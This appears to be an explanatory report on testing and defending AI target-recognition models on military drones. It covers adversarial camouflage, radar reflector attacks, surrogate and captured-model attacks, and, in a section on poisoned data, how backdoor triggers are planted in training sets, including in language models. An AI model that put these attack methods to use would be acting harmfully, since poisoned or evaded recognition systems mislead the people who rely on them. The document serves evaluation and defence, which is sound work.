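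*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes a limit on all work of this kind, which is that how well a pattern can perform in a real scene depends largely on how accurately the rendering software reproduces that scene. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits photographs directly instead of rendering scenes. It reports that its patterns carry over to other detectors and to the physical world, but notes that the method doesn't model the vehicle's shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint.

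Researchers who design such patterns still consider the problem unsolved. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on clothing that hides people, calls physical camouflage "highly challenging", particularly against drones, because the view and the light keep changing.

### Radar attacks, so far only simulated

An imaging radar does not detect colour. Most proposals for deceiving one use corner reflectors, pieces of metal that send a radar pulse straight back, adding a bright spot to the image. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated the use of these reflectors against a network that recognises 99.6% of MSTAR's vehicles. The fooling rate is the share of images that the network recognises correctly without the reflectors but gets wrong with them.

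| What the attacker knows | Reflectors | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact direction of the radar | 1 | Up to 99.2% |
| Direction to within 45 degrees | 1 | 47.3% |
| Nothing about the direction | 4 | 69.1% |
| Nothing about the direction | 8 | 82.2% |
| Reflectors placed at random | 4 | 7.4% |

Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knows exactly where the radar will be. The 99.2% result shows how much that assumption helps, although in that case the team also tested each arrangement of reflectors on the same image it had used to compute the arrangement. Random reflectors did little harm, unlike the random patches in the camera tests, so most of the effect here comes from the computation.

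The simulation leaves out several things that could weaken the attack. It ignores pulses that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and the possibility that the hull hides a reflector from the radar. It also assumes that the attacker knows the radar's specifications and can place every reflector precisely. Camus and colleagues' comparison of two simulators showed that such simplifications matter, so an arrangement computed in simulation may well behave differently in a real radar image.

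Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system, and newer radar work doesn't appear to change that. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, propose weakening parts of the radar image in a way that resembles electronic jamming, but claim only that the attack has strong potential to be built. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, slightly warp the finished image, with separate limits for the vehicle and the ground around it. They observe that SAR recognition networks rely too much on the background, which agrees with Shaya's experiments. Their attack has no obvious physical counterpart, because an enemy can't warp the radar's image of the ground.

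### What the attacker has to know

Most of the figures so far assume that the attacker has full access to the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients. Du and colleagues defend this assumption as the worst case for the defender. Assuming full access is a reasonable way to find the limit of the damage, but a buyer also needs to know how much damage an attacker with less access could do.

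An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the model, which means sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording how the score changes. This takes about 10,000 queries for a 10,000-pixel image, though better methods need fewer. This kind of search is far too slow for an enemy who can only watch drones fly over a road, because each pass gives one yes-or-no result and some passes destroy a truck.

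The attacker's remaining option is to compute a pattern against a surrogate, a model he can inspect, and hope that the pattern also fools the target. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that different networks often misclassify the same altered image, even when they were trained on different data.

Early results on whether physical patches made for one detector also fool another were mixed. Du and colleagues say that patches for YOLOv2 transferred poorly to YOLOv3, while Adhikari and colleagues cite a study in which patterns made for YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN. In Long and colleagues' tests on stored images, patches computed for one of the four detectors and used on another succeeded 45% to 57% of the time. The average was about 50%, compared with 64% for patches used on the detector they were computed for. In the radar simulation, reflectors placed to fool one network fooled a different one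 76.9% of the time, but the rate was lower for most other pairings, and one network resisted all the transferred attacks fairly well.

These tests give the attacker an unrealistic advantage. Long's team trained all four detectors on the same drone images, and Lemeire's team trained all five networks on MSTAR. A real enemy doesn't have the developer's images or labels, and Lemeire and colleagues point out that such a difference in data may make a pattern less likely to transfer from one model to another. An attacker can partly compensate by computing a pattern against several surrogate models at once, as *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* does.

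### Captured drones and public detectors

According to Du and colleagues, an attacker could have full access to a model if it is a known public one, or if the attacker has obtained a copy and reverse-engineered it. Both can be true of the model on a military drone.

Russia's V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, whose code and starting weights anyone can download. The developer's further training will have changed those weights, so the public version is only a surrogate, though probably a better one than a detector picked at random, since its structure is the same. The owner of the targeted vehicles also has an advantage over the drone's developer, because he can photograph his own trucks from every angle and in all weathers.

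Both sides recover crashed drones. If the weights are unencrypted, an attacker who captures a drone can get full access to the model and no longer has to rely on a transfer attack. Encryption like that of the Ukrainian firms makes this harder, but it doesn't necessarily stop the attacker from querying the model, because a drone that still works will process whatever is in front of its camera. An evaluator should therefore check whether the recognition software will run outside an authorised mission.

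There is no well-attested public case of an army computing a pattern from a captured model and using it in the field. DARPA's *SABER*, the web page of a US programme for testing military AI against deliberate attack, says more generally that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". An army that had done this would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

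### Distance and the number of frames

The camera tests on cars viewed from above all took place within 100 metres, but the Hornet acquires targets from 300 to 500 metres away on average. At 400 metres, a camera with the 60-degree lens from the earlier example records about four pixels per metre. A 1.2-metre patch would be 5 pixels wide and, from a low approach, only about one pixel high. At that size, the camera would record hardly any of a computed pattern beyond a smudge of colour. A narrower lens would record more. Even with the 60-degree lens, a pattern covering the whole side of a truck would be about 30 pixels long.

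As the drone closes in, it records the pattern in more detail, but by then it may have found the truck. To protect the truck, the pattern has to work at every distance from which the drone could lock on.

Published success rates usually count frames or single images, but a drone films for many seconds. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 90% of frames. In 20 seconds at 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the truck in about 60 of the 600 frames. If the software alerts the operator after any detection, the pattern fails to prevent an alert. If an alert requires at least five detections in one of the 60 successive ten-frame blocks, and detections in different frames are independent, the chance of an alert is only about 9%.

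However, frames are not independent. A pattern tends to fail for a whole run of frames, for instance while the truck turns or comes out of the shade, and the rule requires a run of detections. The true chance could therefore be much higher than 9%. It could also be lower, if the pattern works throughout some passes and fails throughout others. A trial should run the complete software, including the tracker, and report the share of passes in which the drone finds the truck.

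An attacker can also target the tracker. Woo and Lee mention a printed patch that disrupts both detection and the matching of objects between frames. A bright pattern without this effect may, like the stripes, make the truck easier to follow once the drone has locked on.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. During training, the software attacks the current version of the network and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images:

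minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, training the network on attacked images lowered its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, because random changes seldom combine in a way that fools the network. When the network trained on attacked images got one wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the error rate may be higher against an attacker who takes many smaller steps.

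The trained network was about as resistant to images computed against the original network, which fooled it 19.6% of the time. Images computed against the trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time.

For a vehicle detector, the equivalent is to paste computed patterns onto the vehicles in the catalogue. This takes a lot of computing. Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics card to compute a single patch, and the developer has to update the patterns as the network changes. The defence may also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as it did for RODEO's detector of unknown images. An evaluator should ask for accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, and should test with a kind of pattern the developer didn't use in training.

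### Spotting patches, and proofs that a patch can't matter

Other defences look for the patch itself. Adhikari and colleagues describe one that smooths areas where brightness changes abruptly and another that masks areas with an unusual amount of detail. Their own team was developing software to flag suspected patches for an operator to judge.

An attacker who knows about such a filter can include it in the optimisation and search for a pattern that both fools the detector and passes the filter. Adaptive attacks like this have defeated many published defences. Carlini and Wagner, for example, reported in 2017 that MagNet and another proposed defence "are not robust to adversarial examples". A test of a patch filter therefore means little unless the attacking team knew how the filter works. Adapting a patch can also weaken it. When Adhikari and colleagues made their small patch less colourful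 so that people and software would find it harder to spot, it lost much of its effect on the detector.

Certified defences try to prove that an attack within set limits cannot change the model's answer, and one way to do this is by voting. For example, the software might divide an image 100 columns wide into 100 overlapping vertical strips, each 10 columns wide and starting one column further along, with the last ones wrapping round to the left edge. It classifies each strip separately, and each classification counts as one vote. A patch up to 8 columns wide can touch at most 17 strips (10 + 8 − 1). If the vote is 70 for "tank" and 30 for "truck", the patch can at worst change it to 53 against 47, so the answer remains "tank" whatever the pattern. If the vote is 65 against 35, the patch could change it to 48 against 52, so there is no guarantee.

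The proof covers any pattern up to the stated width, including those nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't help against a pattern that covers the whole vehicle, because that pattern touches every strip containing any of the vehicle. The method also needs 100 classifications per image, and a narrow strip of a distant truck may show too little to classify. In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues could cite certified patch defences only for classifiers, first on small images and then on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They expected detectors to be harder to protect, since detectors must also find the object. A proven answer can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that a patch can't change it.

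### What DARPA's programmes found

DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find defences that work against broad classes of attack. The programme's web page, *GARD*, describes existing defences as effective only against particular attacks. Budget papers quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) call them brittle and attribute this to weak testing and a focus on individual attacks.

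Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said in March 2024 that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The remarks DefenseScoop reported include no success rates. GARD's clearest public product is a set of testing tools: a software testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a collection of images for measuring how physical patches affect detectors. Evaluators can use all three even if defences don't improve. DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal year 2024 and requested no further money for it.

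DARPA started its SABER programme in response to the complaint that nobody had tested complete military systems. The agency's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratory conditions, with control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says there is no well-developed way to assess the battlefield AI already in use. SABER is to set up a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air vehicles of kinds that could enter service within one to three years.

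AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, reports four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises. DARPA's public pages describe the aims and the set-up but give no results. The set-up is still useful to a buyer. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team gets different amounts of information about the system, to show how much difference access makes. The team must also consider several sensors at once: colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone.

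### A trial with different levels of access

A buyer can apply the same idea on a small scale to a model its own side plans to use. In this invented example, a drone makes 40 passes over one truck in each of four finishes, under the same conditions and with the threshold the weapon will use.

| Finish | Passes in which the drone finds the truck | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | 36 | 90% |
| Random pattern | 30 | 75% |
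| Pattern computed with a public surrogate | 22 | 55% |
| Pattern computed with the model itself | 8 | 20% |

The drop from 90% to 75% on random patterns shows the effect of unfamiliar paint, which more varied training images might fix. The further drop to 55% shows the damage an enemy could do before capturing a drone. Once the enemy has captured one and can read the model's weights, 20% is the figure to plan for. Without the row for random patterns, the buyer would attribute the whole 35-point drop from 90% to 55% to the attacker's computation, although 15 of those points came from the unfamiliar paint.

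The team that computes the patterns should know about every defence in the software and have time to adapt to it. It should also try to make the drone report trucks that aren't there, since most published tests on vehicles measure only whether a pattern hides them. Retraining changes the model's weights, so an old pattern may fail against the new version while a newly computed one still works. The team therefore has to compute new patterns for each version, because otherwise testers could mistake an ordinary update for a defence.

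## Retraining the model on data from the field

Developers respond to striped paint, new decoys and computed patterns by collecting pictures of them and retraining the model. The enemy may change the paint again before the update is ready, and the update may make the model worse at things it did well before. An evaluator therefore has to judge the updating process as well as the model.

### The update cycle and its delays

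Retraining starts with collecting footage, and a new object is rare at first. One of the few published figures comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of its sound for training, and then updates all its stations remotely. Collecting pictures of a rare vehicle can take longer. If a unit films 100 trucks a day and 2% of them have a new pattern, it needs 25 days to film 50 examples.

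More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. But a strike drone destroys its recording when it explodes, so the developer gets only the video sent back over the radio link. The developer therefore gets the least footage from drones that fly through the heaviest jamming, which are the ones that most need the onboard model.

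People then draw a box around each object and name its class. Labelling 10,000 frames with three objects each takes 83 hours at ten seconds a box. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that cleaning data, labelling it and training the model are always the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. He considers good labels far more important than a good model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and said his system had trained on "millions" of videos.

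Letting the current model propose the bounding boxes saves time, but the model may miss the vehicles that prompted the update. If it misses a striped truck and the annotator does too, the frame enters the training set with no box around the truck, and the new model learns to classify striped trucks as background.

Retraining a small detector may take only hours. The developer then compresses it for the drone's chip and tests it again, which can mean waiting for snow or fog. Installing the update is harder than on Zvook's networked stations, because someone may have to connect each stored drone to a computer. A force whose drones use different chips also needs a separate version for each chip. Operators can then watch for new failures, but a drone that attacks without a link sends back no record of the images its model processed.

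In this invented timetable, the steps follow one another.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Collect footage | 7 |
| Label | 3 |
| Train and compress | 2 |
| Retest | 4 |
| Distribute | 7 |
| Total | 23 |

If each paint scheme lasts L days and updating the model takes D days, the model is up to date for (L − D)/L of the time, or never if D is larger than L. If an update takes 23 days, the model is up to date 62% of the time when schemes last 60 days and 23% of the time when they last 30. A crew can repaint a truck in a day without knowing anything about the model, but repainting a whole fleet takes longer, and the old training images remain useful until the last truck has changed.

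Letting users retrain the model themselves can shorten the cycle. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Unveils Adaptive Edge AI Tools Upgraded Software* (2026) describes tools that let customers add target classes to Sightline's onboard models using their own mission data. This is a product announcement and doesn't show how well the retrained models work.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

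On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's government opened its battlefield data to companies and allied countries that want to train models for drones. The prime minister called it an experimental project, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data for training AI drone* (2026). In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, the Ministry of Defence described millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. It said the same data had already been used to train the networks that find ground and air targets in DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system.

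In August, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence admitted Ukrainian companies to the training platform, Avengers Labs. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*, the dataset holds 5 million frames, mostly from DELTA, of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Applicants must not be under sanctions, do business in Russia or occupied territory, or have owners or managers with ties to Russia.

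Britain became the first foreign partner of Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers still fighting. Companies train their models inside a closed system and cannot download the footage. *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (LB.ua, 2026) reported in September that Britain would choose up to 12 companies within weeks, and that Ukrainian export controls would follow. More than 30 Ukrainian companies were already training models, and three products made with the platform were in use at the front. *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos to Train Artificial Intelligence* (Fakti.bg), citing the New York Times, reports that access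 is free but companies must license the resulting software to Ukraine's army.

The closed system protects the footage but makes the developer's work harder. Ukraina.ru's *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), a hostile commentary from a Russian state outlet, points out that an engineer whose model confuses a wooden dummy with a howitzer needs to see the frames where it failed. It also warns that a model trained on footage from cheap, shaky front-line cameras may lose accuracy with a better lens. CSIS reports that a manufacturer can ask the platform for footage that matches its own drone's altitude, camera and resolution, which partly addresses the camera problem.

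The number of frames is a poor measure of how varied they are. Ukraina.ru calculates that the dataset might be only about 46 hours of continuous video, full of nearly identical pictures. Five million frames would last that long at 30 frames a second, but the ministry's figures suggest that it samples more sparsely. If the frames come from between 10,000 and 90,000 flights, each flight supplied about 50 to 500 on average. A buyer should ask how many flights, places and different vehicles each class includes.

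### What the ministry claims for the result

The ministry states that a detection system trained on this dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It does not explain how it counted "all" targets. Suppose people and software together found 1,000 vehicles, and the software found 700 of them. If both missed another 500, the software's true detection rate would be 47%. The ministry also gives no false alarm rate. The 70% figure is for software that analyses video inside DELTA, so it doesn't carry over to a compressed model on a drone.

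An earlier ministry statement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, is even harder to interpret, because a count of detections does not show how many vehicles the software missed and might include the same truck several times.

Fakti.bg reports that the head of one company told the New York Times that false signals during his model's training were below 5%. If this means that 5% of the model's detections were false, it is a good result, at least on the training material. If it means that one frame in twenty contained a false alarm, a camera recording 30 frames a second would produce 1.5 false alarms every second. 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* presents the 5% as typical of models on the platform, a broader claim than the executive made about his own product.

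### Footage of targets that someone found

Combat footage mostly shows vehicles that a pilot, an analyst or a model detected. Suppose 1,000 trucks use a road, 200 of them under nets, and drones find 80% of the plain trucks and 30% of the netted ones. The footage then shows 640 plain trucks and 60 netted ones, so about 9% of the filmed trucks have nets, compared with 20% of the trucks on the road. A model trained on this footage has few examples of netted trucks to learn from and may miss more of them. If later drones rely on that model, the next batch of footage will contain even fewer.

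The way an army handles its video can add to this bias. According to CSIS, DELTA's streaming service, VEZHA, prioritizes live video with a lot of activity over reconnaissance flights above fairly empty fields, which makes sense for analysts who are short of time. But if annotators take their frames from the same queue, the model trains on few frames where the correct output is no detection. VEZHA's later analysis partly offsets this because it concentrates on blurred and high-altitude footage, in which people easily miss things.

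A fixed camera has less of this bias because it records every vehicle that passes. The team behind Avengers Labs started in 2022 with cameras along Ukraine's main roads. When Russian forces left the north and the fighting moved to open country, those recordings and the models trained on them became less useful, so the team had to switch to drone footage.

Annotators can also relabel old recordings. If a satellite image or an intercepted message later shows that a launcher was in a particular wood, they can find the drone video of that wood and label the launcher that everyone missed.

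### Labels after a strike

When a drone attacks a vehicle, its footage often doesn't show what the vehicle was or what happened to it. The last picture comes from just before impact, and jamming may cut the video earlier. Operators told CSIS that only about 10 to 15% of missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones succeed, so an annotator cannot assume that a vehicle was destroyed because the video ended close to it. A second drone sent to check may film only smoke. If the target was a convincing decoy, it may stay labelled "rocket launcher" in the training data permanently.

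Random labelling mistakes do limited harm. If annotators label 5% of trucks as tanks at random, the model still trains on 19 correctly labelled trucks for each wrong one. Consistent mistakes are worse because the model can learn them. If annotators always label trucks under nets as tanks, the model will learn to do the same. As Ukraina.ru notes, such a mistake in a shared dataset would reach every company that trains on the data. The Avengers team wrote labelling rules because volunteers and private companies were helping with the work. The rules only make labelling consistent, so annotators who follow them can still mistake a plywood launcher for a real one.

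The same labelling errors can distort test results. Suppose 10 of 100 objects labelled "rocket launcher" in the test set are really decoys. A model that recognises all the launchers and rejects all the decoys scores 90%, while a model that labels all 100 objects as launchers scores 100%. The test labels therefore need confirmation from a second source, such as wreckage, a close-up flight or a picture from another angle.

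### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by placing misleading examples in its training data. An enemy could post misleading pictures on social media, where Ukrainian companies collect some of their training data, or stage a scene for the other side's drones to film. Ukraina.ru adds that stolen accounts become a bigger risk as more companies join the platform.

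Crude poisoning lowers the model's accuracy, which an ordinary test can detect. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label. Training then minimises

Σ J(θ, x, y) + Σ J(θ, x + m, y*)

The first sum covers the ordinary examples and the second covers the poisoned ones. As before, J is the penalty and θ is the network's weights. The mark is m, and y* is the label the attacker wants. A large network can keep both sums low, so it works normally until the mark appears, and a test set without the mark will not reveal the poisoning.

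In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a special sticker. After they retrained the network for another task, this trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average. Drone developers who start from a publicly available network therefore cannot assume that their own training will remove a trigger.

An attacker may need to poison very few training examples. In 2021 Carlini and Terzis planted a trigger in a model that learns from captioned pictures by altering 0.01% of its data, or 300 of 3 million images. The same share of 5 million video frames is 500, or about 17 seconds at 30 frames per second. In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models of very different sizes, though the larger models had trained on far more text. If recognition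 models behaved the same way, a bigger catalogue would give little protection, but neither experiment tested a vehicle detector.

The attackers in these experiments also controlled the labels or captions. An enemy who stages a scene for drones does not, so he would need a scene that trains the model to make mistakes even when it is labelled correctly. For example, if all his decoys had the same marking and the annotators correctly labelled them as decoys, the model might learn to identify decoys by the marking and ignore a real launcher that had it.

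All of this comes from research or reasoning. There is no well-attested public case of Russia or Ukraine planting a trigger in the other's recognition model, and Ukraina.ru mentions poisoning only as a risk. However, a successful attack might look like an ordinary miss, so the victim might never report it.

A developer can limit the damage from bad field data by recording where each frame came from, who labelled it and which versions of the model were trained on it. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer can remove its frames and retrain. A digital signature added by the drone shows that nobody changed the file afterwards, but annotators need a second view of the scene to judge whether it was genuine. The developer can also cap the share of each class's frames that comes from any one source, and train the model with and without each new batch to see which answers change. Testers can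 paste markings that occur mostly with one class onto vehicles of other classes and check whether the model mistakes them for the first class.

### Forgetting

Retraining a model on new images alone can damage what it learned from the old ones, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a toy truck detector computes a raw score of 2g + s − 1.5, which the usual formula converts into a confidence score. Here g is 1 for a green object and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 for a truck-shaped object and 0 otherwise. After the developer retrains it on striped trucks and on green bushes that had scored too high, the raw score becomes −g + 2s − 0.5, and a green truck's raw score falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

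| Object | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain green truck | 82% | 62% |
| Striped truck | 38% | 82% |
| Green bush | 62% | 18% |

The new version does well on everything in the new batch. But at a threshold of 70%, it no longer reports a plain green truck, which the batch did not include. The STORE study measured a similar loss in real detectors, whose scores on ground-level views fell after further training on drone images.

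The usual remedy is to mix old images into the new batch, so that training minimises J_new + λ × J_old, where λ sets how much the old images count. In the toy model, a raw score of 3s − 1.5 would give 82% for both trucks and 18% for the bush, but the loss does not favour this solution unless the batch includes plain trucks. Developers can also freeze most of the network and retrain only its last layers, which protects the old features but limits what the model can learn. Customers who retrain a supplier's model on their own mission data may not have the supplier's original images, so they need to test especially carefully for forgetting.

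### Compression for the onboard chip

Developers train a model on large graphics cards and then shrink it to run on the drone. The most common method, quantisation, rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size q:

w' = q × round(w / q)

An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, which are about 0.008 apart if they span −1 to 1. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, about 0.13 apart over the same range, so a weight of 0.05 rounds to zero. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks a network with 20 million weights from 80 megabytes to 20.

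The rounding errors slightly shift the raw scores, which are the model's outputs before conversion to percentages. This matters most for objects near the threshold. If compression lowers a raw score by 0.2, a clearly visible truck drops from 95% to 94%, but a distant truck drops from 52% to 47%, and a model with a 50% threshold no longer reports it. Average accuracy may barely change even though the model now misses many small, faint targets that it used to detect.

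Quantisation often rounds the signals between layers too, and the developer sets their range from a sample of images. If the sample contains only summer daylight, signals from snow scenes may fall outside the range, and the chip cuts them off at its limit. The sample should include every condition in which the weapon will operate. Better chips would reduce the need for compression. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes a joint project to explore low-power chips.

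### A regression test with a rule for rejecting the update

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that worked before. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of recordings for every condition the model has handled and runs each new version on all of them. The Avengers team keeps a validation set that doesn't overlap with its training data. The set shows a given tank in different colours and camouflage, with anti-drone nets, and hidden in bushes.

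Running the update once before compression and once on the drone's own chip shows where any loss comes from. The example is invented and uses the same recorded passes for all three columns.

| Condition | Passes | Version in service | Update before compression | Update on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truck, clear day | 200 | 184 | 182 | 180 |
| Striped truck, clear day | 100 | 45 | 85 | 82 |
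| Plain truck, snow | 100 | 72 | 60 | 59 |
| Cold truck, night | 100 | 70 | 69 | 58 |
| All passes | 500 | 371 | 396 | 379 |

The retrained model finds far more striped trucks than the version in service, and more in total. But it finds 13 fewer trucks in snow, and it misses nearly all of those even before compression, which suggests forgetting. At night it finds 12 fewer, and it misses 11 of those only after it is compressed to run on the chip. The developer should add snow images to the training batch for the first problem and change the compression for the second.

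The evaluator should write the rule for rejecting an update before seeing the results. It might, for example, reject any update that loses more than 5 percentage points in any required condition, or that raises the false alarm rate by more than a tenth on recordings of empty ground and civilian traffic. This update would fail because of its results in snow and at night, despite its better total.

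Small losses can be due to chance, so the evaluator should also compare the two versions pass by pass. The update might miss 17 snow passes that the old version got right and get 4 right that the old version missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. With only 20 snow passes, a similar loss would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

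Rejecting the update leaves the force with a model that misses more than half of the striped trucks. If the problem is urgent, units could use the update on clear days and keep the old version for snow and night. Specialised models make this easier. The Avengers team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, analysed drone video more accurately than a single large one. But someone has to load the right version before each flight, and the weather may change during it.

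The fixed test set has to grow, because later versions of the model must still handle each new paint scheme or decoy. As in the field trials, the evaluator should also keep some recordings in reserve. None of this works for a model that keeps adjusting its own weights in service (continual learning), because the version used in an attack is no longer the one that passed the test.

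## Deciding what the model may be relied on to do

Before launching a drone, a unit has to know what it may rely on the recognition model to do on a particular road in particular weather. Besides testing the model, someone has to turn the results into limits on its use, decide what the drone does when it reaches a limit, and check that the planned use is lawful.

### From test results to an operating envelope

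An operating envelope is the set of sensors, angles, ranges, weather conditions and places in which tests have shown the model to work, so a single figure can't define it. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems claims his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In his demonstration, some vehicles near the foreground scored up to 90% and those further back scored less. These figures appear to be the model's own confidence scores, which may differ from how often it is right, and they are given without a range, season or false alarm rate.

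In the invented example below, the unit sets two rules before the trial. The model may select targets itself only if the evaluator is 95% confident that the model wrongly reports no more than 1% of civilian vehicles. It may propose targets to an operator if the evaluator is 95% confident that this error rate is no more than 5%, and if the model finds at least 70% of military trucks.

| Condition | Trucks found | Civilian vehicles wrongly reported | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Permitted use |
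|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, 200–400 m | 92% | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | Select targets |
| Clear day, 400–800 m | 81% | 4 of 300 | 3.0% | Propose targets |
| Snow, 200–400 m | 45% | 0 of 40 | 7.2% | None |
| Night | No flights | No flights | Unknown | None |

The model made no false reports in snow, but 40 passes are too few to rule out a false-report rate of 7%. More flights might lower that limit, but they would probably not improve the 45% figure.

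The drone can check some of these limits itself, such as its height, the camera angle and the brightness of the scene. It can also check a map boundary if its navigation still works under jamming. The launching crew can see whether it is snowing at the launch site, but that may be 100 kilometres from the road. No instrument can detect that the enemy has changed its decoys, so the envelope also needs an expiry date and a rule that suspends it when a new disguise appears.

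### Declining, handing over and aborting

The drone can ignore a single object that the model fails to recognise and keep searching. It should stop searching if fog covers the whole scene, because every score is then suspect.

Handing the decision to a person requires a working link, which a drone under jamming may not have. The plan must cover what the drone does when no answer arrives. If the drone is set to attack unless someone objects in time, losing the link has the same effect as approval.

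Aborting is harder for a drone with a warhead than for a camera drone because the armed drone has to land or crash somewhere safe. A drone that can fly for 60 minutes and needs 25 to reach the road has 35 minutes to search if it never returns, but only 10 if it must be able to fly home. Evaluators should test these fallbacks as well as recognition, for instance by cutting the link at different times and flying the drone into fog or towards its boundary.

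### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model makes an error with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it makes none is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 0.99%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

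| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One error raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and two errors raise it to 628. Each trial must also give the model a chance to make the error in question, so three hundred passes over tanks can't be used to estimate how often the model reports a bus as a tank.

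Passes on the same day over the same vehicles are not independent. In the extreme case, where every pass on a given day has the same result, 300 passes over ten days amount to ten trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 26% instead of 1%. A developer can also get a clean record by testing enough versions. A model with a true error rate of 1% gets through 300 trials without an error about 5% of the time. If a developer submits 20 such versions, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

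Even a proven 1% rate of false reports on civilian vehicles may be too high. At that rate, a drone that passes 50 civilian vehicles in a flight has about a 40% chance of making at least one false report.

The calculation covers only conditions like those the evaluator sampled. An enemy, unlike bad weather, will look for the model's weaknesses, and once a decoy works he can build many more. In tests with decoys and disguises, the opposing team's best result is therefore more informative than its average.

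### What an operator can see in the time available

Many forces rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. That person usually sees a worse picture than the model receives, because the link compresses the video. Interference can remove more detail, and the picture may arrive late.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in 14 seconds. If it needs the last 150 metres to turn away safely, the operator has 9 seconds to look, think and answer. An operator whose three drones all find something at once has 3 seconds for each.

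According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, hitting a target with one first-person-view drone currently takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. RFE/RL suggests that the Hornet's way of attacking could let one operator oversee several drones. That would require fewer soldiers, who are scarce, but it would also remove people who might notice a mistake.

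### Experiments on deference to machines

People often accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the information to reject it, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) tested this with students in a simulated flight task. One group had only the gauges, and another also had a computer that monitored them and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although they could see accurate gauges that contradicted it.

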